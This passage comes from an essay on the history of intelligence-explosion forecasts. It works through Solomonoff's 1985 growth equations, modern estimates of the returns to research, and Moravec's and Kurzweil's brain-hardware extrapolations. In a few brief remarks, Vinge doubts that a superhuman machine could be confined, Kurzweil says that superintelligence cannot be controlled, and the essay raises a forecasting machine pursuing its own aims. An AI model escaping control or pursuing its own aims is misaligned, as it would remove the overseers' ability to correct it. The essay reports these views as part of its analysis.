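| Turing | Butler | Names *Erewhon* in his 1951 talk |
| Wiener | Butler | Names him four times in his 1960 article |
| Samuel | Wiener | Published a reply in 1960 and criticised him again in 1981 |
| Good | Turing | Worked with him during the war; cites his 1950 article in 1962 |
| Good | Wiener | Reports a conversation with him in 1959, about models of neurons |
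| Good | Von Neumann | Lists a paper of his on automata in 1959 |
| Good | Samuel | Cites his work on checkers in 1962 |
| Vinge | Good and Ulam | Quotes both in 1993 |

There is no similar evidence that Good had read Butler, and his reference lists from 1959, 1962 and 1965 do not include him. Butler's influence may have reached Good through Turing. The two men worked together at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and according to Barrat they discussed intelligent machines and played chess and Go there. But they had those conversations years before Turing's radio talk, and nobody knows whether they mentioned Butler.

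Good and von Neumann probably both borrowed the phrase "critical size" from nuclear physics, where a critical mass of uranium is enough to sustain a chain reaction. Von Neumann had already used it for the point at which automata begin to produce better automata, but Good probably did not take it from him. Good cited a different paper, and von Neumann's Illinois lectures did not appear in print until 1966.

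The clearest line of influence runs from Good to Vinge. Vinge quoted Ulam's recollection and Good's argument one after the other, and applied the word "singularity" from the recollection to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion.

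## Solomonoff's equations for machine researchers, 1985

In 1985, the American scientist Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) wrote two equations for how fast machines would design better machines. Good had argued that this would happen but wrote no equation for its speed. Together, Solomonoff's equations describe a research community that adds machines to its human members until its size becomes infinite on a definite date.

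Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago, where he discussed the logic of prediction with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. During the 1950s he held half-time jobs in the electronics industry. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* lists him among the ten or so people at the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where artificial intelligence got its name, and adds that he stayed the whole summer. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, dates his main discovery, algorithmic probability, to 1960. This method predicts how a series will continue by considering every computer program that could have produced the series so far and giving short programs more weight than long ones. Vitanyi, in *Ray Solomonoff, Founding Father of Algorithmic Information Theory*, calls him the first inventor of the wider field that grew out of such ideas.

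The 1985 paper is much less technical. Its five pages in a management journal are mostly about what machines would have to achieve and how society should respond.

### Seven milestones

Solomonoff listed seven milestones in the development of AI, only the first of which had been reached when he wrote. An online copy of the paper adds calendar years that he did not give, so the table lists those years separately.

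| Milestone | What it is | Solomonoff's own estimate | Years added by the transcriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth conference | Already past | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, and much more likely 2 to 25 | 1986–2035 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps as little as 5 or 10 years after B | 1991–2045 |
| D | A computer that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | Same as C | 1991–2045 |
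| E | Problem solving near human level in chosen fields, such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D | 2001–2055 |
| F | Capacity near that of all computer scientists together | Not much more than 10 years after E | 2011–2065 |
| G | Many times that capacity | Within about 11 years, in a worked example | 2022–2076 |

The transcriber used the widest range for Milestone B and read "a few years" as ten. Using the range Solomonoff thought much more likely, and reading "a few years" as three to five, puts Milestone E between about 1995 and 2025.

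Solomonoff called Milestone B the most critical bottleneck. He wrote that too few people were working on general theory because the commercial success of expert systems had drawn many bright graduate students into industry. An expert system applies a large stock of facts and rules in one narrow field, imitating the reasoning that human specialists are aware of. He suspected that the more interesting human abilities are mostly unconscious and may work differently, in which case adding more expert systems could not reproduce them.

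Milestone C had seen little progress. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, though successful in several fields, could not find good rules of thumb for itself. Solomonoff thought learning was essential for Milestone D. The meaning of a word changes with its context, often subtly, and he doubted people could program all these shades of meaning by hand.

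Milestone E matters most for the equations, because from then on people can buy machine researchers. Training the first such machine would be very expensive, but its owners could copy its memory into other machines at little cost. Solomonoff wanted the first machines to work on mathematics and science, especially computer science, because computer scientists make computers cheaper.

### The two equations

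The model has five symbols:

- *t* is the number of years since the start.
- *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines. At the start it is 1, meaning the human community alone.
- *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, compared with the start, so it also begins at 1.
- *R* is the yearly spending on machine researchers. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has.
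- *A* is a constant that sets how quickly researchers make computing cheaper.

The first equation describes spending:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

Each year the community grows by the amount spent multiplied by what a dollar buys. The second describes research:

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

Here ln *x* is the natural logarithm of *x*, and its rate of change is the percentage growth rate of *x*. A community twice as large therefore makes computing cheaper at twice the percentage rate. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years with the human community alone, so *A* is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Once the machines match the human community, *c* is 2 and the halving time drops to two years.

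Combining the equations takes three steps. The second can be written as d*x*/d*t* = *Acx*. By the first, *x* equals (d*c*/d*t*)/*R*, so

d*x*/d*t* = (*A*/*R*) *c* (d*c*/d*t*)

The rate of change of *c*² is 2*c* (d*c*/d*t*), so *x* rises by *A*/2*R* for every unit by which *c*² rises. Since both begin at 1,

*x* = 1 + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2*R*

Putting this into the first equation gives Solomonoff's result:

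d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

When *c* is large, the *c*² term outweighs everything else. Growth is then hyperbolic, as in d*X*/d*t* = *gX*^φ with φ = 2.

The date of the infinity point comes from adding up the time needed for each small increase in *c*, from 1 all the way to infinity:

*T* = ∫ d*c* / [*A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*]

If *R* is greater than *A*/2, the answer is *T* = 2 arctan(*s*)/(*As*), where *s* is the square root of 2*R*/*A* − 1. For *R* = 1, *s* is about 3.25 and *T* is about 4.5 years. A similar formula covers smaller values of *R*. The times that Solomonoff printed are all slightly too long:

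| *R* | Printed time to infinity | Exact time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.0 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.4 years |

The errors are too small to matter. Money makes surprisingly little difference, since spending a hundred times as much shortens the time to infinity by a factor of less than five. Any positive amount is enough to get there eventually. Spending buys the first machines, but after that most of the growth comes from cheaper computing.

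### The worked example

Solomonoff guessed that in 1985 hardware with the computing power of one human brain cost 10 million dollars. He counted the whole computer science community as ten thousand such machines, which would then have cost 100 billion dollars. If the price halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold by 2025, to 100 million dollars. Someone who then spent 10 million dollars a year would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity in the first year, so *R* is 0.1. His equations reach infinity 11 years later, in about 2036.

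Most of the growth comes at the end. The machines reach Milestone F, matching the human community, after 5.3 years. The combined community is 10 times its starting size after 9.8 years and 100 times after 10.9 years, and it becomes infinite about six weeks later. Solomonoff thought that infinity was "a bit high" but that a factor of at least 100 was very likely, and he counted that as Milestone G. On these figures, G comes between five and six years after F. The transcriber put it 11 years after F, as if counting the years from when the machines already matched the people.

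The year 2025 is a forecast of when hardware would be cheap, and it does not depend on when anyone finds the general theory of Milestone B. The same equations show what happens if suitable software arrives before or after 2025, with spending fixed at $10 million a year.

| Software ready in | Hardware cost of 10,000 machines | Time to infinity | Infinity point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $3.1 billion | 27 years | 2032 |
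| 2025 | $100 million | 11 years | 2036 |
| 2045 | $3.1 million | 2.7 years | 2047 |

Delaying the software by forty years moves the infinity point by only 15 years. But the delay makes the change far more sudden, because cheap hardware is already available when the software arrives.

Far more hardware is now available than Solomonoff allowed for. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers on its existing computers. This assumes AI that does research as well as an expert and costs about as much to run as today's systems. Even the lower figure is 200 times Solomonoff's community of 10,000. With *c* at 200, the cost of computing would halve every week under his second equation.

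### Where the equations stop working

Solomonoff did not believe the community would become infinite. When infinities appear in science, he wrote, they usually show that the equations break down near the infinity point. He thought the weakest part of his argument was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see enough new technologies coming to cut costs by several more factors of ten, but beyond that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

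In Solomonoff's equations, computing per dollar must improve about 8,700-fold in 11 years for the community of machine researchers to grow a hundredfold. At the old pace, that improvement would have taken 52 years. Roughly a hundredfold of it comes in the final year, and by the end the cost of computing is halving every 15 days. Nobody could design a new chip, build a factory for it and deliver it in 15 days, however many researchers were working on the design. Chan and colleagues point out that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

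Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves a general result about such delays. If each trip around a self-improvement loop takes at least some minimum time, such as a day, then only a finite number of improvements can happen before any given date, and if each improvement is finite, so is the total. The total can reach infinity by a given date only if the time per trip shrinks towards zero fast enough. The size of each improvement hardly matters as long as the total keeps rising without limit.

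This rules out an infinity point but not a very fast explosion. Growth could speed up as long as people can shorten the loop, then continue at a high but constant exponential rate, and finally level off. Ord finds this sequence plausible. He also warns that even research running steadily at ten times its present speed would bring many of the dangers.

The second equation also leaves out experiments, since its only input is the number of researchers. AI research today uses large amounts of computing power for experiments, and Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether this would slow automated researchers. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest AI systems, the limited data suggest that better software could not cause an explosion by itself. The obstacle is much smaller if small experiments reliably show what will work at large scale. Automated researchers would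 still have some waiting to do in either case, since training a leading model can take three months or more.

### How harder problems change the result

Even without delays, the equations include no diminishing returns. The thousandth halving of computing cost takes as many researcher-years as the first. The industry's history contradicts this. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

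A small change to the second equation corrects this:

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*/*x*^β

The new symbol β (beta) measures how quickly the work gets harder. If β is 0, the equation is the same as Solomonoff's. If β is 1, each doubling of computing per dollar takes twice as many researcher-years as the one before. The next table repeats his example, with *R* at 0.1, for several values of β.

| β | Size of community after 10 years | After 20 years | Later |
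|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | Infinite since year 11 | – |
| 0.5 | 4 | 81 | Infinite in year 26 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 12 | Doubles every 5.3 years |
| 2 | 2.8 | 6.5 | Each doubling takes longer than the last |

Moderate diminishing returns only postpone the infinity point. At β = 1 it disappears, and growth is exponential but a little slower than the four-year doubling of computing per dollar that Solomonoff started from. Above 1, growth slows permanently. The last three rows differ little over the first ten years, so an observer in year 10 could easily mistake one for another.

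The threshold changes if researchers get in one another's way. Economists allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power λ (lambda). Twice as many researchers get twice as much done if λ is 1, but less than that if λ is below 1, because some of them duplicate each other's work. With *c*^λ in place of *c*, the modified equations lead to infinity only if λ is greater than β, which means the ratio *r* = λ/β has to exceed 1. Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort.

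The same condition appears in most recent models of automated AI research, although they usually describe software. Solomonoff's researchers make new computers cheaper, which doesn't improve the machines already in use. A better program can run on every existing computer, so the whole machine workforce grows as soon as the program is ready. Software research therefore doesn't have to wait for factories, but new ideas still become harder to find.

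### Recent estimates of the returns to research

Chan and colleagues report estimates of *r* by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. But the 90 per cent ranges for two areas extend well below 1, one as low as 0.38.

Chan and colleagues also calculate what would follow if AI did all AI research, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of the central estimates. They start from a doubling of software efficiency every 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, and after roughly 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start. If the doublings continued to shrink at this rate, software efficiency would become infinite about two months later. Chan and colleagues do not predict this, and they note that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as progress meets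 physical limits.

The estimates may be too high because they come from years when AI companies were rapidly adding computing power, and some software improvements work well only on very large systems. Part of the progress credited to researchers may therefore be due to more hardware. On the other hand, most estimates omit improvements made after a model's initial training, and including these could raise *r*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on how to prevent harm from very capable AI, describes the evidence for hyperbolic growth in software as "not conclusive" but advises preparing for it.

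A model with a single number for research capacity also implies that enough poor researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Tasks that still need people limit progress if only efficiency improves, and the same machine labour is spread over more tasks if only capability does. An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both.

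Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency figure is barely above the threshold, with a 95 per cent range from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of simulations that vary all the uncertain quantities. Better knowledge of the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether one occurs. Solomonoff's equations cover only efficiency, because he began them at Milestone E, when a machine can already do a computer scientist's work. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

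Cunningham and colleagues estimate the threshold differently. They measure AI systems on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results, and ask how much each extra point raises the productivity of AI research. By their rough calculation, progress would accelerate without more people or computers if each point raised productivity by at least 15 per cent. They put the gain so far at about 9 per cent per point, using a figure reported by AI company staff that they believe is too high. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so it may later reach the threshold.

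All these calculations hold the supply of computers fixed, whereas Solomonoff assumed that 10 million dollars a year would go on buying more. He kept that spending constant even as the machines transformed science. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) let economic growth fund more research and progress in one field help another. In one of their simulations, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a mathematical singularity within six years. The result depends on the strength of these links, but it shows that a feedback loop too weak to produce runaway growth alone may do so in combination with others.

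Hardware may be a more promising route to acceleration than software, though a slower one. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives odds of about 50 per cent that the software loop could sustain acceleration alone, about 65 per cent for better chip technology, and about 80 per cent for producing more chips. The chip technology loop is essentially Solomonoff's. The percentages are the research group's judgements, and they concern whether progress would keep speeding up, not how soon it would become dramatic.

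These estimates are too close to the threshold to rule out either explosion or ordinary growth. Solomonoff concluded that any positive spending leads to infinity because he set β to 0, an assumption nobody now defends.

### The four-year halving and current prices

A cost that halves every four years falls by about 16 per cent a year. The price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability, such as a given score on a mathematics test, has recently fallen much faster. Chan and colleagues cite measurements of 9-fold to 900-fold drops a year, depending on the ability. At the slowest rate the price halves about every four months, and at the fastest about every five weeks.

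Solomonoff counted only the cost of hardware, whereas these figures also reflect software improvements that get the same answer with less computing. Chan and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the decline in the price of running a model to software. For training, they estimate that every 4.5 months or so, software improvements alone double what a given amount of computing achieves. Cunningham and colleagues, who cover a longer period, report that the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026, or by half every nine months.

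The combined price is the better measure for Solomonoff's purpose, because a buyer of machine researchers cares about what they can do, not how many calculations they perform. If *x* stands for thinking per dollar and initially doubles every 4.5 months, with *R* still at 0.1, his equations reach infinity in two years instead of 11. But a faster start doesn't remove diminishing returns, so growth would still slow down if β were above 1.

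### Second thoughts about large machines

Solomonoff added two afterthoughts to the paper and expected them to partly cancel out. He thought he might have underestimated the hardware cost of a human-equivalent machine by a factor of 3 to 10. With costs halving every four years, this would delay his example by about 6 to 13 years. He also thought he had probably overestimated, by at least as much, how large a machine would have to be to match the computer science community.

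Solomonoff explained the second correction by the way scientists communicate. Two who work separately produce about twice as much as one, but two who communicate very well produce far more. His motto was that two experts sharing one head are better than two sharing a room. People have to put their ideas into words, which carry little information, and they have poor access to concepts that others have never expressed. The parts of a single large machine could share everything in full detail.

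In the notation above, this means that λ is well above 1. A machine community could then accelerate even if ideas became harder to find fairly quickly. The average of 1.40 used by Chan and colleagues seems to support Solomonoff, but only weakly, because it comes from human researchers, who have none of the advantages he attributed to a single machine. Ho and Whitfill also counted those researchers by the number of people publishing papers in each area. If the true workforce grew faster than that number, the estimate of λ is too high. Both Tadepalli and Ord describe models in which λ is at most 1. Good had raised the opposite possibility in 1962, that a very large brain might be impossible to organise.

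### A century of inventions in one year

Solomonoff tried to convey what it would be like to live beside a scientific community 100 times the size of the one of his day. He listed the previous century's achievements, including relativity, quantum mechanics, automobiles, airplanes, space travel, fission power, fusion bombs, lasers and computers. Any one of them might take a person years to understand. He asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year.

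The comparison treats inventions as if they depended only on the number of people thinking about them. Engineers had to build and crash many airplanes before they had useful ones. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far more capable than people might not greatly speed up technology as a whole, because experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time. Rapid progress would probably come first in subjects like mathematics and programming, where researchers can check results on a computer.

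Solomonoff worried that society would have no time to adjust. Although new technologies had usually spread slowly, people had often used them badly. He gave the example of nuclear energy. After decades of thought and enormous expense, he wrote, its military use had achieved neither military goals nor security, and nuclear power in the United States had cost far more than expected.

Solomonoff hoped the machines could help with the problem they created, partly by explaining each new technology in terms people understand. He expected the general theory of Milestone B to reveal a lot about the human mind, which would make good explanations easier. He thought people would be foolish to use a technology at all if they could not possibly understand it. Society already relies on many devices that few of their users could explain, so someone would have to decide whose understanding counts. Competition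 would also make the rule harder to follow, since a company or country that obeyed it could fall behind one that did not.

Second, the machines could predict the results of social policies. Solomonoff listed several limits on such predictions, including imperfect models, too little computing power and the randomness of quantum mechanics. He also noted that people may feed the machine selected data to get the answer they want, or bias the reply, even unintentionally, by how they phrase the question.

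The most interesting limit is that a public prediction can change what it predicts. If a forecaster announces that a road will be jammed, drivers may avoid it and leave it empty. In such cases there may be no public forecast that would come true. A forecast can also make itself true. If a forecaster announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail, while a forecast that the bank is safe would have kept it open. Either forecast would be correct if published, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one.

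Solomonoff saw that someone would then have to choose between futures, because many people might be hurt in one accurate prediction and nobody in another. He suggested giving the machine "ethical guidelines" or letting a human intermediary decide which prediction to publish. Either arrangement would give whoever controlled the forecasts a great deal of power over events. He did not say who should write the guidelines or appoint the intermediary, or discuss whether the machine might pursue its own aims when choosing.

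## Dates read off the growth of computing power, 1983–2005

Solomonoff's worked example rested partly on guesses about the price of a computer as powerful as a brain and how quickly that price would fall. Other forecasters of the period based their whole timetables on the same two numbers. They estimated how many calculations a human brain performs each second, plotted how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money had bought in past years, and extended the line. The year the line reached the brain's figure was their date for human-equivalent hardware, meaning a computer with about the processing capacity of a brain, whatever its software can do.

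### Moravec scales up from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, needed a way to convert nerve tissue into computing power. He chose the retina because its job is fairly simple and robot vision programs already did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, made the conversion in four steps:

1. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, looking for edges and movement at a million points in each. That makes 10 million detections a second.
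2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (one MIPS is a million instructions per second).
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS.

The last step is the least certain. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and put the brain at 1,500 cubic centimetres. Those dimensions show only that the brain is at least 30,000 times as large. The step also assumes that brain tissue does as much computing as the same volume of retina. By Moravec's figures, the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neuron count would put the brain at only a million MIPS. He preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the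 retina.

Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, or one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov might plausibly use his brain for chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, and he took this agreement as support for his estimate. But nobody had measured that efficiency. If the brain had ten times the capacity Moravec estimated, the same comparison would have implied an efficiency of one three-hundredth, which would have sounded just as plausible.

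The 1998 estimate was his third. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled how his figures had changed:

| When he made the forecast | Instructions per second to match a brain | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer | In about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
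| 1988, in *Mind Children* | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | By about 2030 |

Between the last two forecasts, the required capacity rose tenfold and the price of the machine fell tenfold, so a dollar had to buy a hundred times as much computing. The date hardly moved because new data showed that the price of computing had fallen faster than Moravec had expected. The higher requirement and the faster fall in price happened to cancel out, so the agreement between the forecasts is little reason to trust the date.

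### How far an error moves the date

In 1990, according to Moravec, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS, his estimate for the brain, takes 26.6 doublings. He reported that computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. The next table applies each rate from 1990 onwards to his estimate for the brain and to estimates ten times lower and higher.

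| Doubling time | Brain worth 10 million MIPS | 100 million MIPS | 1 billion MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2013 | 2017 | 2020 |
| 18 months | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| 24 months | 2037 | 2043 | 2050 |

A tenfold error in the brain estimate is 3.3 doublings and moves the date by three to seven years. The method is attractive because a forecaster can be badly wrong about the brain and still name roughly the right decade. Errors in the doubling time move the date much further because they accumulate over all 26.6 doublings. A doubling time of two years instead of one delays the date by 27 years.

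The date also depends on the price of the computer the forecaster assumes. In 1998, Moravec thought the largest supercomputers, which cost tens of millions of dollars, were within a factor of a hundred of a brain's power and would pass it within a decade. But he expected nobody to spend $20 million on imitating one person when millions of real people were available for much less. He therefore based his forecast on a $1,000 machine, which put his date about 20 years later.

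This economic argument conflicts with another point in the same paper. Moravec expected factories to train robots on very large computers and then copy the results into thousands of cheap machines. An expensive computer used this way would be worth far more than one worker, so its owners would have reason to build it well before the price fell to $1,000.

### Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence

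Vernor Vinge predicted in a 1983 column for the magazine *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. In the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he said history would then reach a point that nobody could see beyond, which he compared to the centre of a black hole. He thought this already troubled science-fiction writers, because they could not write a realistic story about an interstellar future.

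Ten years later, Vinge added the dates of 2005 to 2030, which he based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive:

- Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single intelligence.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman.
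- Biologists might improve the human brain.

Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. That reason is weaker than it seems, because by his own account the first three depend largely on better hardware, so all three could fail if hardware stopped improving.

He suspected the third route was much easier than building a thinking machine from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human brain. He thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the highest score on any written intelligence test.

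Vinge based his claim that prediction fails beyond the singularity on an analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such trials much faster than people would differ from people as much as people differ from animals. People could not foresee what those minds would do, just as an animal cannot foresee human history.

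Vinge distinguished "weakly" superhuman minds, which are like human minds running very fast, from "strongly" superhuman ones, which are better in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. People could in principle follow the work of a merely fast mind if they had enough time, so his claim that prediction fails beyond the singularity depends on strongly superhuman minds being possible. Even then, some prediction would be possible, since such minds would still have to obey the laws of physics. Vinge himself guessed, for example, that the world beyond the singularity would still have uses for machines of merely human ability.

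Vinge also doubted that people could keep a superhuman machine confined.

Vinge described what readers should expect to see if he was wrong. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants had agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power within 10 to 40 years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave the computers of the day short by a factor of ten billion. Closing that gap would take 33 doublings, or about 50 years at 18 months each. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. In *The Technological Singularity*, a set of notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) kept to his original dates and still thought a singularity the most likely outcome, barring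 a catastrophe.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought the computing trend was one case of a general law. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that each stage of a technology supplies better tools for making the next, that success attracts more money, and that when one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. He counted five methods of computing by then, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census to integrated circuits.

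His model comes down to two equations:

*V* = *c*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*

Here *V* is computing power per dollar, *W* is knowledge about how to build computers, *N* is total spending on computing, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants. Together they give

d(ln *W*)/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*N*

If spending is constant, the right-hand side is constant and growth is exponential. If spending itself grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, and the result lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil called it double exponential growth. (The final formula in his derivation contains a slip and grows more slowly than that, but his equations do lead to the result he wanted.)

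Kurzweil also published a formula that fits the record of twentieth-century computers. Its doubling time falls from about 4 years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and 8 months in 2045. To estimate the brain's capacity, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection. The result is 20 million billion calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Under his formula, $1,000 buys that much computing in about 2023.

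With Moravec's lower figure for the brain's computing power, the same formula gives about 2017. With a figure ten billion times higher than Kurzweil's own, it gives 2049. Kurzweil was right that even large errors in this figure would hardly matter on his curve. The dates therefore depend almost entirely on the curve, including a long stretch for which he had no data. From 2000 onwards he also counted a type of calculation used in neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculation. That assumption alone made his dates about six years earlier.

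### How he arrived at 2029 and 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected supercomputers to have enough capacity to imitate human intelligence by 2010 and personal computers to have it by about 2020. He thought scientists would have good models of the brain's software by the mid-2020s. From these forecasts, he concluded that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning judges could not tell its conversation from a person's. He usually gave the year as 2029.

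The date of 2045 has a different basis. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation from the book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. By then the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new computers will therefore perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, about as many as all human brains together.
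3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so each year's new computers will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
4. That will transform human life so deeply that it deserves the name singularity.

The last step is the weakest. Kurzweil decided that adding one humanity's worth of computing each year would not be enough to count, but that adding a billion times that much would. AI Impacts points out that it is unclear why the smaller amount would not already be profoundly disruptive. If he had chosen a million instead of a billion, his date would have been several years earlier.

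Computing per dollar would also have to grow very fast between the first step and the third, rising a billionfold in about 13 years, or doubling every five or six months. On the curve Kurzweil published in 2001, the same rise takes 23 years.

### A smooth curve or a sudden break

Kurzweil left 16 years between the first machine with human-level intelligence and the singularity. Good and Vinge expected a much more sudden change. In a 2008 essay that Gizmodo quotes, Vinge described a "hard takeoff", in which one experiment finally succeeds and the result transforms the world within hours. He pointed out that malicious computer programs had already spread fast, and that early humans could change things far faster than other animals.

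The forecasters disagreed about what would happen when machines took over research. Good and Vinge thought this would break the old trend, because the researchers themselves would start to improve. Solomonoff's equations express this by adding machines to the number of researchers. Kurzweil's equations have no such term, and growth speeds up in them only because spending rises. He expected machines to redesign themselves faster and faster, but he thought this would keep the trend going once it became too fast for people. If he was right, forecasters could extend the curve past the date at which machines match people, but if Good was right, a curve based on human researchers is of little use for predicting what comes after that date.

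Kurzweil also expected people to merge with their machines, with tiny robots in the bloodstream linking brains to computers. He argued that the resulting civilisation would still be human, because people had created it. That argument leaves open whether people could control the machines. Kurzweil (2006) wrote in *Reinventing humanity* that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled", although he expected the good uses of the new technologies to outweigh the bad.

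### Hardware is not software

A fast computer without the right program is no more intelligent than a slow one. Moravec's academic adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought the computers of the early 1970s were already powerful enough. He thought the field lacked ideas, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec replied that AI researchers had never had a fair chance to find out. Computers became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because more research groups had to share less funding. After 1990 that power doubled every year, and programs soon began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. A robot using vision could follow a white line with 1 MIPS but needed 100 to follow a road. Faster computers also allowed programs to learn from examples. The text-reading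 programs of the late 1980s relied on programmers' descriptions of letter shapes, but the best ones of the late 1990s learned everything from data.

This is good evidence that a lack of computing power had held the field back, and that learning can replace some of the programmer's work. But his examples stopped at about 10,000 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of his figure for the brain, so he had to assume the pattern would continue. He did allow time for the software. In *Scientific American*'s "Rise of the Robots" (2008), he expected robots with computers of 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about 20 years after his date for the hardware.

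Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He planned to get the software by copying the brain's design, and argued that brain scanners were doubling in resolution every year. By 2005 scientists had modeled about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. However, more detailed scans do not guarantee a proportionate gain in understanding. AI Impacts adds that Kurzweil's argument shows only that software will progress fast in some sense, not that it will be ready when the hardware is.

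The objection concerns when human-level machines will arrive, and a critic can accept it without rejecting Good's view of what would happen next. The mathematician and computer scientist Jack Schwartz, who was sceptical about progress in AI, granted in 1987 that if AI was possible, superintelligence might follow rapidly. If the software came late, the change would only be more abrupt, as in Solomonoff's worked example.

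### Exponential trends that become S-curves

Nothing physical grows exponentially forever. The physicist Theodore Modis argued that such growth normally follows an S-curve, which eventually levels off, and that the pace of change was already near its peak.

The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so no one can tell from early data alone which of the two a technology is following. If a technology can improve by a factor of 1,000 at most, then when an exponential trend would have improved it 100-fold, the S-curve has improved it 91-fold, a difference that would disappear in the scatter of real data. When the exponential would have reached 10,000-fold, the S-curve is at 909-fold and nearly flat.

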